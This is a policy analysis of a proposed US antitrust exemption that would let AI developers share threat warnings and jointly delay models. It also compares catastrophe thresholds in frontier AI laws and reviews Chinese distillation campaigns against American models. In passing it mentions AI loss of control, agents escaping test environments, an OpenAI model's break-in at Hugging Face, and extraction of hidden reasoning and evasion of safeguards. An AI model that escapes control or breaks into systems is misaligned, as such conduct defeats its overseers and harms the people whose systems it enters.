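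Almost any joint delay gives developers some commercial benefit, because each can go on selling its current model without fear that a rival will release a better one. The companies do not fail the test merely because they benefit, since an effect of the delay is not necessarily a purpose of it. But if an executive wrote in an e-mail that a pause would help earn back the cost of the last model, a plaintiff could use the e-mail to argue that revenue was a substantial purpose.

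The definition also increases the effect of each addition to the list. If Congress added fraud, companies could exchange warnings about fraud, and fraud prevention would no longer count as an "other purpose" in their existing work on cyberattacks. With a short list, companies must keep that work focused mainly on the few covered risks. Anyone who receives information under the exemption must use it for a covered purpose and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. A developer that learned of a jailbreak this way and used the information mainly to block sexual images could lose its protection. This problem will be common because many safeguards serve several purposes.

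### Burden of proof and notice

A company that relies on the exemption must prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill requires. Just Security lists this burden among the safeguards against abuse, and it will deter some shams. But it also makes the bill less reassuring to cautious lawyers. A judge can rarely decide what a company intended without documents and witnesses, so a plaintiff with a plausible story could often keep a case going well past its early stages. Even if the company won, it would already have gone through the expensive litigation its lawyers wanted to avoid.

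For an agreement to delay or limit AI to be protected, the companies must also send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division before acting, naming the specific covered risk and the scope of the restriction. They cannot agree to a pause for commercial reasons and look for a suitable risk after somebody sues. An agreement to slow the whole field, which Amodei has in mind, would need a notice tying it to at least one of the six covered risks. The companies do not need the department's approval, though, and the bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a pause. The notice is also exempt from public disclosure, so customers and smaller rivals may never learn what it contained.

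The attorney general can ask a court to stop an agreement, but the grounds are narrow. If the companies prove their purpose, the government must show that the agreement will probably increase covered risks overall. It cannot object that the agreement greatly harms consumers for a tiny gain in security. Harm outside the list would not count either. For example, if the delayed model were much better than existing tools at finding images of child abuse, the months without it would not count against the agreement under this test.

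### The gap in the bar on boycotts and price-fixing

The bill provides that subsection (a)(1), the information clause, does not permit price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. It has no equivalent provision for subsection (a)(2), the delay clause, and the sponsors' summaries do not mention the difference. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page guide from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists boycotts and price-fixing under the heading "What Stays Illegal" without qualification. It also says companies must notify the department before any coordinated action, although the bill requires notice only of delays and limits.

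It makes sense to treat delays differently because a joint refusal to release a model can look like a boycott of the customers who want it, and a flat ban on boycotts might have cancelled the permission that the delay clause gives. This does not explain why there is no bar on price-fixing. But companies would struggle to fit an open agreement on subscription prices within the clause, because such an agreement is not a way to delay or limit AI.

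The gap is more serious where companies limit somebody else's product. Suppose three cloud providers agree not to host any model that fails a biosecurity test they designed. They are limiting the deployment of AI and name a weapons risk in their notice, but they are also keeping a start-up off the market. The start-up could rely on the bar on boycotts if it applied. Otherwise, the case depends on whether the providers can prove their purpose. Similarly, two developers might divide their customers, with one serving hospitals and the other banks, arguing that each could then vet its own sector more thoroughly.

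When a legislature includes a limit in one clause and omits it from the next, courts often infer that the omission was deliberate. The companies would make that argument, and the sponsors' summaries would be weak evidence against it. The 2015 cybersecurity act avoids the problem by applying its bar to the whole exemption. That act also bars companies from exchanging customer lists and plans for future competition. The new bill omits those two bars, perhaps because companies can hardly trace fake accounts without discussing customers, or time a delay without discussing their plans.

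Congress could close most of the gap by extending the bar to delay agreements and specifying that companies are not boycotting anyone when they hold back their own products under a proper notice. This change would matter even more if the bill covered more risks. If it covered lawful but harmful content, the cloud providers in the example could refuse to host a model because they disliked the views in its output.

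### Earlier versions

The text changed considerably in five weeks. Latta submitted the first of three versions in June 2026 as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Schiff and Banks filed the second on 13 July as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill. It is printed in the Congressional Record, on pages that begin with *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). The third version, the separate bill, followed ten days later.

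| Point | Latta amendment, June | Senate amendment, 13 July | Bill, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the delay clause protects | Exchanges of information or assistance to coordinate strategies | The same | Coordination and agreements |
| Who receives notice | Attorney general and FTC | Attorney general | Head of the antitrust division |
| Infrastructure harm to "national economic security" | Included | Included | Omitted |
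| Self-improvement must create | A "reasonable risk" | A "reasonable risk" | A "substantial risk" |
| Where distillation appears | Under unauthorised access | Under unauthorised access | There and under foreign threats |

The list of risks became slightly narrower. "Security, national economic security, national public health or safety" is a standard formula in federal law on critical infrastructure, so a judge would notice that one of its terms had been removed. The sponsors also moved the paragraph on foreign nations from fifth place to first. The new order has no legal effect, but it fits the way they have presented the bill.

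The range of protected conduct grew over the same weeks. Latta's delay clause covered exchanges of information to coordinate strategies, and a court might have hesitated to apply it to a binding agreement. The bill expressly covers agreements. His amendment had the same one-sided bar on boycotts, but what that bar omits matters more now that the delay clause protects the agreements themselves. His amendment also withheld the exemption whenever the attorney general or the FTC determined that companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", which let the agencies object to harm to competition itself. Under the bill, they can no longer object on that ground once the companies have proved their purpose.

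The bill also changes the definition of "exclusive purpose." Latta's version measured how much of "the use of the information or assistance" served other purposes, so a company could lose protection because of what a recipient did later. The bill applies the test to the action itself and addresses later use by requiring internal controls. This is fairer to a company that shares a warning in good faith with a careless rival.

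### Status in Congress

None of these versions had clearly become law by early December 2026. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee reaches the floor only if the committee allows it. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In the Senate, Schiff and Banks filed their amendment on 13 July, and a vote to open debate on the defence bill failed by 50 to 46 the next day. The amendment was then still awaiting action.

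Reports from September differ on what happened next. Asianet Newsable reported that one unnamed person had told Bloomberg that negotiators had added the exemption to the defence bill. On 17 September, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, described the effort in the past tense, writing that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year, although her headline used only "sought". The two accounts are compatible if the exemption was in a negotiating draft over the summer, but neither establishes that it would be in the final text.

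In early December, negotiators had still not released the final package. Eastland reported that it might appear within days and that congressional leaders had approved adding three bills on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Her report does not mention the antitrust exemption, but its subject was the chip bills, so the omission is weak evidence about whether the package includes the exemption.

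The separate bill has moved even less. FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists only one step after introduction, a referral to the House Judiciary Committee on the same day. The House version has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). But the bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the defence package omits the exemption, the sponsors will probably have to start again.

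### Supporters and critics of the scope

The bill's supporters want it for different reasons. The press release for the bill, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), presents it chiefly as a defence against Chinese espionage, as does the Heritage Foundation's statement in the release. Encode AI, an advocacy group, also mentions a serious loss of control, and the AI Policy Network mentions autonomous improvement. Health-ISAC, through which hospitals and other health organisations share warnings, expects the bill to protect patients. The bill's list of risks is broad enough to cover something each group cares about. Including content moderation would have made it harder to keep the conservative groups' support.

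Google's statement is less specific. The company welcomes the chance to collaborate on "much-needed standard and benchmarks", which sounds broader than sharing warnings about espionage. The bill would easily cover a benchmark for weapons uplift, but it would not cover most of a general benchmark such as AILuminate, which includes questions about defamation and financial advice.

The press release calls the exemption "narrowly tailored" and describes threat-sharing and defensive measures, but it does not mention agreements to delay AI. Just Security, whose writers helped to shape the bill, openly defends these agreements at length. One of its examples concerns government testing. A recent executive order asked developers to give officials 30 days with a new model before release, and earlier reports had suggested 90. A company that offered the longer period alone would fall behind its rivals,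 so several might want to offer it together. This is a good case for protecting some delays, but it does not require a clause that covers limits of any length on all development and use.

Critics have mostly attacked the idea of an exemption and paid little attention to the six paragraphs. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* relays that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies told The Hill a waiver might strengthen the largest developers. The bill's defenders reply that small companies could use the exemption too, which is true, but a start-up may be the target of other companies' agreement rather than a party to it. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The bill's delay clause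 would already allow much of this, provided the companies can link the slowdown to a covered risk.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, rejected all such proposals on 30 September. "No to the antitrust exemption," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wants companies to pay for the damage their recklessly designed AI agents cause. His examples were an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room and one that shuts down a bank. Paragraph (C) would probably cover cooperation to prevent the first, but coverage of the second is less certain now that the sponsors have removed national economic security from the bill. Hawley's liability rule would apply to both without a list of covered risks, but it would not help a developer that wanted to warn a rival before the damage occurred.

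## Casualty and damage thresholds in frontier AI laws

The Schiff–Banks bill lists kinds of danger but sets no minimum for deaths or losses. Congress could instead borrow from the laws that regulate frontier developers directly, which define a catastrophe partly by its size. California enacted one such definition in SB 53, a September 2025 law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety practices. New York's RAISE Act originally used a different definition, but the legislature replaced it in 2026 with wording very close to California's. The definition in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to put frontier developers under federal oversight, also follows California's. The one in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, resembles New York's original version.

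| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July text | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 | 100 or more |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
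| Causal link | Foreseeable and material risk that the model will "materially contribute" to the harm, in a single incident | As in California | As in California | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by the model; no single-incident limit |
| How the harm must arise | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; evasion of control | As in California | As in California, but adds cyber weapons and covers any help with weapons that is not publicly available | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it |
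| Exclusions | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute; lost share value | As in California | As in California | None in the definition |
| Purpose | Duties to publish and report | Duties to publish and report | The same duties, plus audits and emergency orders | Shield from liability |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Pending in committee | Introduced on 4 February 2026 |

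Each definition sets a threshold for casualties or damage and requires the harm to arise in one of several listed ways. A model that gives terrible financial advice with human supervision creates no catastrophic risk under any of these definitions, even if its users' losses exceed the damage threshold.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Schiff–Banks bill. It is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version. The July text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk, but the rewrite would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech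 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of AI that helps to build new models. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Neither account mentions a change to the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

### Duties to report and a shield from liability

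The definition determines what developers must plan for and report under the California and New York laws, which LawAI, a research institute on AI law, describes as imposing transparency and incident-reporting requirements. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same wording but would attach more consequences to it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers would also have to pay for an annual audit, and very large ones would have to retain a licensed outside verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

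The Illinois bill uses its definition for the opposite purpose, to protect a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer published and followed a safety protocol, published a report on the model, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could therefore face ordinary lawsuits if its model seriously injured 99 people but might owe nothing if it seriously injured 100. This would give the developer a reason to argue in court that the harm met the threshold, and the victims a reason to dispute it.

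No legislature wrote these definitions to exempt agreements between competitors. A threshold works well for a duty to report harm because, after an accident, hospitals can count the injured and insurers can estimate the damage. A developer unsure whether losses will reach $1 billion can report anyway, since an unnecessary report does little harm. But competitors usually cooperate on safety before any harm occurs, when nobody knows how large it would be.

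A developer with a duty to report has an incentive to conclude that its model poses no catastrophic risk, and a regulator can challenge that conclusion. Developers that want to delay their products together have an incentive to conclude instead that the risk is enormous, and customers are harmed if they exaggerate it.

The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include stolen model weights and loss of control, whether or not they cause harm. California's law counts those two events only if someone dies or is injured. The difference would matter for a case like the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, which killed nobody. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, describing what seems to be that break-in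 as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

### A worked example: the fraud tool

Suppose several developers discover that their models can run a new kind of automated fraud, and they want to agree to withhold the feature that makes it possible. To use invented figures, there is a 2% chance that the fraud will spread through a payment network and cause $5 billion in losses. Otherwise it will cause $40 million. An antitrust exemption covers risks of more than $1 billion in damage. Whether it covers this one depends on how the statute measures risk.

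The expected-loss test multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds the results. A 2% chance of a $5 billion loss contributes $100 million, and a 98% chance of a $40 million loss contributes $39.2 million. The expected loss is therefore about $139 million, so the agreement falls far short of the $1 billion threshold. The chance of the larger loss would have to exceed about 19% for the expected loss to pass $1 billion.

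If the threshold applies to the worst plausible case, the agreement qualifies easily, provided that a court accepts a 2% chance of a $5 billion loss as plausible.

If the threshold counts only harm already caused, the agreement does not qualify on the day the developers meet, because nobody has yet lost money to the fraud. It would qualify only after the larger loss had occurred, when holding back the feature could no longer prevent it.

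The last test, actual harm, is useless for preventive cooperation, although it suits a liability shield like the one in Illinois, where a court looks back at an injury. Expected loss seems more reasonable but excludes the disasters that most concern supporters of an exemption. If a model created a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that killed 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be 10, well below the threshold of 50. A test based on the worst plausible case would cover that pandemic, but it would also cover much else, because a competent lawyer can describe some route from almost any capable model to a billion-dollar theft.

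California's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" is closest to the worst plausible case, because it requires some probability of a harm above the threshold and doesn't average that harm with milder outcomes. But neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act specifies how probable a material risk must be, so the answer in this example depends on whether 2% is enough. Another part of the FRONTIER Act is closer to expected loss, because outside verifiers must judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The verifiers would have access to the developer's unredacted records, whereas companies relying on an antitrust exemption would supply the probability and size of the loss themselves.

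The California and federal definitions also count theft by deception only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed the fraud tool, even the $5 billion loss would probably fall outside both definitions. Developers seldom know in advance whether a person or the model will direct a fraud, and their warnings to each other would be equally useful in both cases.

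### Adding small harms together

Most frauds take modest sums from many people. Suppose the tool takes $2,500 from each of 500,000 victims. The losses total $1.25 billion, but the California and federal definitions require them to come from a single incident. The developers would argue that one model ran one campaign, while a plaintiff would argue that it committed 500,000 separate thefts. The FRONTIER Act does not define "single incident", so a judge would have to decide which reading applies.

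Insurance disputes show how hard it can be to decide what counts as one event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers went to court over whether the two aircraft had caused one "occurrence" or two. The insurance paid up to about $3.5 billion per occurrence. In 2004, one jury found a single occurrence for some insurers, and another jury found two for others. The policies differed, and some did not define "occurrence". Incidents of AI fraud would be even harder to count, because a model can run thousands of conversations at once and change its method between them.

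If Congress dropped the single-incident limit, as the Illinois bill does, and let companies add losses together, the threshold would exclude very little. Americans reported losing more than $12 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the FTC, so fraud losses added together would meet the threshold every year. If a chatbot had 500 million users and its mistakes cost each of them $3, the total would be $1.5 billion. Counting those losses would let developers of any popular product treat ordinary defects as a catastrophe.

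A middle course is to add together only harms that share a cause and occur within a fixed period. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, has a threshold of this kind. Prosecutors can reach its $5,000 minimum loss by adding up what victims lost in any one year, including losses from a related course of conduct. This works because those losses have already happened, whereas developers would have to predict both the number of victims and whether a court would later consider the harms related.

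### Numbers compared with a named list

Numerical thresholds do have advantages. If a statute requires 50 deaths, no lawyer can argue that three are enough, but lawyers can make that sort of argument about "substantial" and "significant" in the Schiff–Banks bill. A number can also exclude trivial cases without naming them. On its face, the bill's paragraph on loss of control might cover a robot lawnmower that ignores its off switch, but a requirement of 50 casualties would exclude the lawnmower. It would also make it harder to present hateful speech or biased hiring software as a catastrophe, since neither normally injures dozens of people in one incident.

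A numerical threshold does not fix a statute's scope if other clauses are loose. Americans for Responsible Innovation said that drafting problems in the July version of the FRONTIER Act might extend its limits on state law beyond catastrophic risk. The group's president, Brad Carson, warned that the bill might reach state laws on AI safety for patients and consumers, although its definition of catastrophic risk covers few harms of that kind.

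The figures are also arbitrary. New York's legislators lowered their threshold from at least 100 casualties to more than 50 to match California, and nobody had shown that an accident becomes a catastrophe above 50. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, partly to allow for inflation, but not its threshold of $1 billion in damage. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in 20 years would be worth about $550 million in today's money.

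Sharp limits also leave gaps. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, an earlier draft of the same bill based developers' duties on revenue alone, so a rich laboratory with nothing to sell could train frontier models without having any duties. The July text gives every frontier developer some duties, but only those with both revenue above $50 million and heavy spending must publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The same laboratory would therefore be exempt from those two requirements.

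The omission of slow harm is more serious. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over three years, the deaths would exceed the threshold but would not come from a single incident. Theft of a model's weights through espionage may also fall outside the thresholds, because it injures nobody on the day it happens and may never cause a measurable loss. The Schiff–Banks bill can cover that theft because it names the danger and requires no casualties. The bill also omits suicide, but Congress could add it by name without deciding how many deaths make an incident.

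Engineers can also usually tell whether a risk is on a named list. They can check logs to see whether an agent escaped its test environment, and they can test whether a model helps an amateur make a toxin. Estimating how many people the agent or the toxin would have killed is much less certain. A casualty requirement would therefore create the most doubt about antitrust protection when companies exchange warnings, which they often have to do within hours.

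The argument for a numerical threshold is stronger when companies agree to delay or restrict their products, because customers lose more if the danger turns out to be minor. But the companies should not make the estimate alone. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary must normally make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk before suspending a model, and must justify it if the developer asks for a hearing. The secretary can issue a provisional order sooner, on a preliminary determination, but it expires after 45 days. A final order expires after 90 days unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. The Schiff–Banks bill would let rivals agree to a similar suspension with no official finding and no time limit, and adding "more than 50 people" to its list would not change that.

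## Joint action against foreign copying of AI models

A statute that defines AI safety by a casualty threshold would not cover foreign copying of American models unless it also treated national security as a covered risk. That category is hard to draft because copying also takes customers from American developers, so they have commercial as well as security reasons to take the same joint steps. A judge could therefore infer little about their motive from their conduct.

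### How distillation through accounts works

Distillation is a normal technique that developers use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is about laboratories that distill a competitor's model without permission.

To copy a model, a foreign laboratory sends it a very large number of tasks, stores the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The laboratory particularly wants the reasoning the model writes out before answering, because a copy learns more from it than from the answer alone. Developers hide or summarise this text, and copiers look for ways to make the model reveal it.

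Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. Chinese laboratories therefore go through resellers, who open thousands of accounts with false names and stolen payment cards and divide the requests among them. When Anthropic closes one account, the reseller opens another. A single request usually looks like ordinary programming or data analysis, so the copying becomes visible only when somebody notices hundreds of accounts sending variations of the same request. Resellers make this harder by mixing in requests from unrelated customers.

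### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer), made through about 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven laboratories and gives totals for five.

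| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one reseller's network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day operation |
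| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The other two laboratories collected conversations less directly. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors that had recorded their customers' use of Claude, and MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company.

OpenAI described a smaller campaign on 30 September. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning, from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts succeeded.

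The US government has made the same accusation. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in an advisory on 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

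Several developers and the government have now reported similar activity, so large campaigns almost certainly took place, but how much they achieved is much less clear. The reported figures measure traffic, some of which was not new training material. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up transcripts it already had. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI industry. The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026) reports that even the Kratsios memo acknowledges that the copies fall short of the originals, though they cost much less to develop.

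Accusations about particular models can be weaker than the general accusation of copying. Kratsios has said that Moonshot built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Moonshot denied in July that it had distilled K3 from another model. Anthropic's September report says most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to a different class of models, Opus, and describes only one attempt to distill Fable, by Zhipu. In October, anonymous sources alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had copied OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody had independently published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim, and that similar outputs do not prove copying. An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the whole campaign against distillation as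 a new round of technology controls, prompted by American unease about China's open models.

### What rivals have already shared

Developers have cooperated to some extent without an exemption. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. Anthropic had already identified some of the laboratories in its February report with the help of corroboration from other companies, and OpenAI gave the Forum its findings about the July campaign.

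The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, has testified that antitrust law restricts these exchanges. Just Security quotes him as saying that members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. He speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption, but his account is specific and fits the public record. Just Security overstates the case in saying that American companies are not collaborating to stop the copying. The companies seem to compare evidence and then respond separately.

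### The argument for covering national security

Supporters of an exemption argue that copied models lose their safeguards, that copying helps rival states, and that one company sees too little of a copying campaign to stop it alone. The claim about safeguards has some support. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the US government's AI centre later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations, and that Anthropic found the model's safeguards easy to evade.

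Developers would object even to a copy with perfect safeguards, because it would undercut their prices. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* cites an official American estimate that distillation costs the country's laboratories billions of dollars a year. Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) reported that OpenAI, in a memo to Congress, accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. A plaintiff could use that memo to argue that OpenAI had a substantial commercial purpose, which would defeat the exemption in the Schiff–Banks bill. Much of the danger also comes from publishing a model's weights, because anyone can then retrain the model to ignore its safeguards, even if its developer copied nothing. If Congress treated missing safeguards as the danger, the same reasoning would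 support joint action against open models in general, which are often the cheapest competition.

The claim about rival states depends on how much time copying saves them. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. The British AI Security Institute found a smaller change in cyber abilities, where open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. Neither comparison separates the effect of copying from that of Chinese engineers' own work. Still, a shorter lead may matter to a government that needs time to fix its software before hostile states can find the flaws.

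A breach of a developer's terms of service is poor evidence of such a threat. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models, whether the customer is a Chinese military laboratory or a start-up in Ohio. The company has a private interest in that rule and can close the account or sue. American buyers may also gain from the models that result. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called Chinese open models "excellent" and urged the government to let American firms use them. An exemption for enforcing terms of service would let the leading developers protect themselves from this competition even when no foreign state was involved.

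The most persuasive argument for joint action is that no company sees a whole campaign. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, the traffic moved to a second group, which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Zhipu gave up on Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. When suspicious traffic disappears from its own service, a developer cannot tell whether the copying has stopped or moved to a competitor.

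Anthropic's experience is also the best evidence that companies can do a great deal alone. Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the data that copiers harvest from Claude by 90 to 99%. This is an early estimate by an interested party, and CNN Chile reports that Anthropic had not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the new defences. Sources cited by IBTimes UK said that the copying laboratories had responded by turning to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If so, copying fell less across the industry than it did at Anthropic.

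OpenAI could adopt similar defences without any agreement, but they cost money. Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue from distillers, who pay for some of their access. A developer with looser checks can collect that revenue, so stricter security reduces profit in the short run. This is a better argument for common standards than the losses from cheap copies, because it explains why a company acting alone might do too little.

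Joint detection could also catch people who are not copying a model for a foreign laboratory. In early July, independent researchers tested whether they could extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and reported the weaknesses to the companies. Their requests might have looked to an automated detector much like the campaign OpenAI was facing that month. Academics also distil models openly. In an early example, Stanford researchers built Alpaca by training a small open model on about 52,000 outputs from an OpenAI model.

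Anthropic says its detector's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. At 0.1%, the detector would wrongly block 10,000 of every 10 million legitimate requests. If one developer blocks a researcher by mistake, the researcher can use another developer's model, unless the developers share a blacklist.

### Four agreements, from shared warnings to a common refusal

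The least restrictive agreement is to share technical signs of extraction. Just Security cites a list from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a code that two companies can compare without showing each other the text. Each developer then decides for itself what to block. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason to this exchange and probably approve it. The Schiff–Banks bill's information clause clearly covers the exchange if the companies have reason to suspect that one of the four covered nations is involved. They would not have to trace the traffic to a particular laboratory first, because the bill covers the potential for such copying.

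Sharing the identities of suspended accounts is riskier, because it can lead every developer to refuse the same customer. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers exchanged information about contractors who ordered more cement than their jobs required to exploit a guaranteed price. The Supreme Court found no antitrust violation because the sellers were protecting themselves from fraud and had not agreed on how to treat the contractors. AI developers could rely on this decision if each reviewed the names independently. If all of them closed the listed accounts within an hour, a plaintiff would argue that they had an unspoken agreement.

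The names may also be wrong. Resellers use stolen identities and credentials, so a list of suspended accounts would include victims of theft. The bill's information clause would protect exchanging names connected to a covered risk, but its bar on boycotts would forbid an agreement to refuse service to everyone on the list.

Joint defence against copying becomes a group boycott when companies agree on how to treat customers, not just on what information to share. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked cheap copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the agreement illegal and said it would have done so even if the copying were a legal wrong in every state. AI developers who jointly refused to serve suspected distillers would have to show that their agreement was different, and a distiller's breach of their terms of service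 would not be enough.

The leading developers might agree to require proof of identity from anyone sending a large volume of requests. Anthropic already requires this of some suspicious accounts, but under a joint rule a customer could no longer choose a less demanding supplier. The agreement would be a boycott in the wider sense, because the companies would deal only on set terms. A court would probably weigh it under the rule of reason, since the checks have a plausible purpose and the companies would serve anyone who passed. The result might depend on whether a small foreign university could pass as easily as a large bank.

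The bill's information clause does not cover an agreement on identity checks. The developers would have to notify the Justice Department in advance and rely on the delay clause, arguing that the checks limit the use of AI. They would also have to keep any other purpose of the agreement insubstantial, which could be difficult because the same checks reduce unpaid bills and ordinary fraud.

The most restrictive of the four agreements would refuse all customers from a country. One company may normally do this alone, as Anthropic does with China. A joint refusal would cut off many customers who had copied nothing, and it might not stop the copying. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so a ban on customers in China would have missed them.

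US antitrust law may give those foreign customers little help. The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 puts export conduct outside the Sherman Act unless it has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce or on an American exporter's business. A refusal that harmed only buyers in Shanghai might therefore be lawful without an exemption. That could change if the agreement also excluded Chinese companies' American subsidiaries or took sales from an American cloud provider that resold the models. China's competition law might also apply.

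If the Sherman Act did apply, the developers could invoke the bill's delay clause by describing the refusal as a limit on use that protects against a covered nation. The bar on boycotts does not apply to that clause. The developers would still have to connect the refusal to copying by the Chinese state or an entity that it owns, controls or directs, which would not include a student in Shanghai. They would reply that they cannot distinguish the student from a reseller, and the bill does not say how hard they must try. Congress does not need to leave this decision to them, since the government can restrict exports itself, as it did for 18 days in 2026 with two of Anthropic's models.

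Just Security also proposes protecting a restriction that would affect American customers, in which developers might jointly limit their newest models to trusted partners for an initial period. The limit would be joint because a Chinese laboratory needs access to only one of several similar models to copy its abilities. This reasoning is sound, but ordinary customers would lose access to every new model at once, and Just Security acknowledges that a court might treat the agreement as an output restriction that is illegal per se.

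### How to limit "national security"

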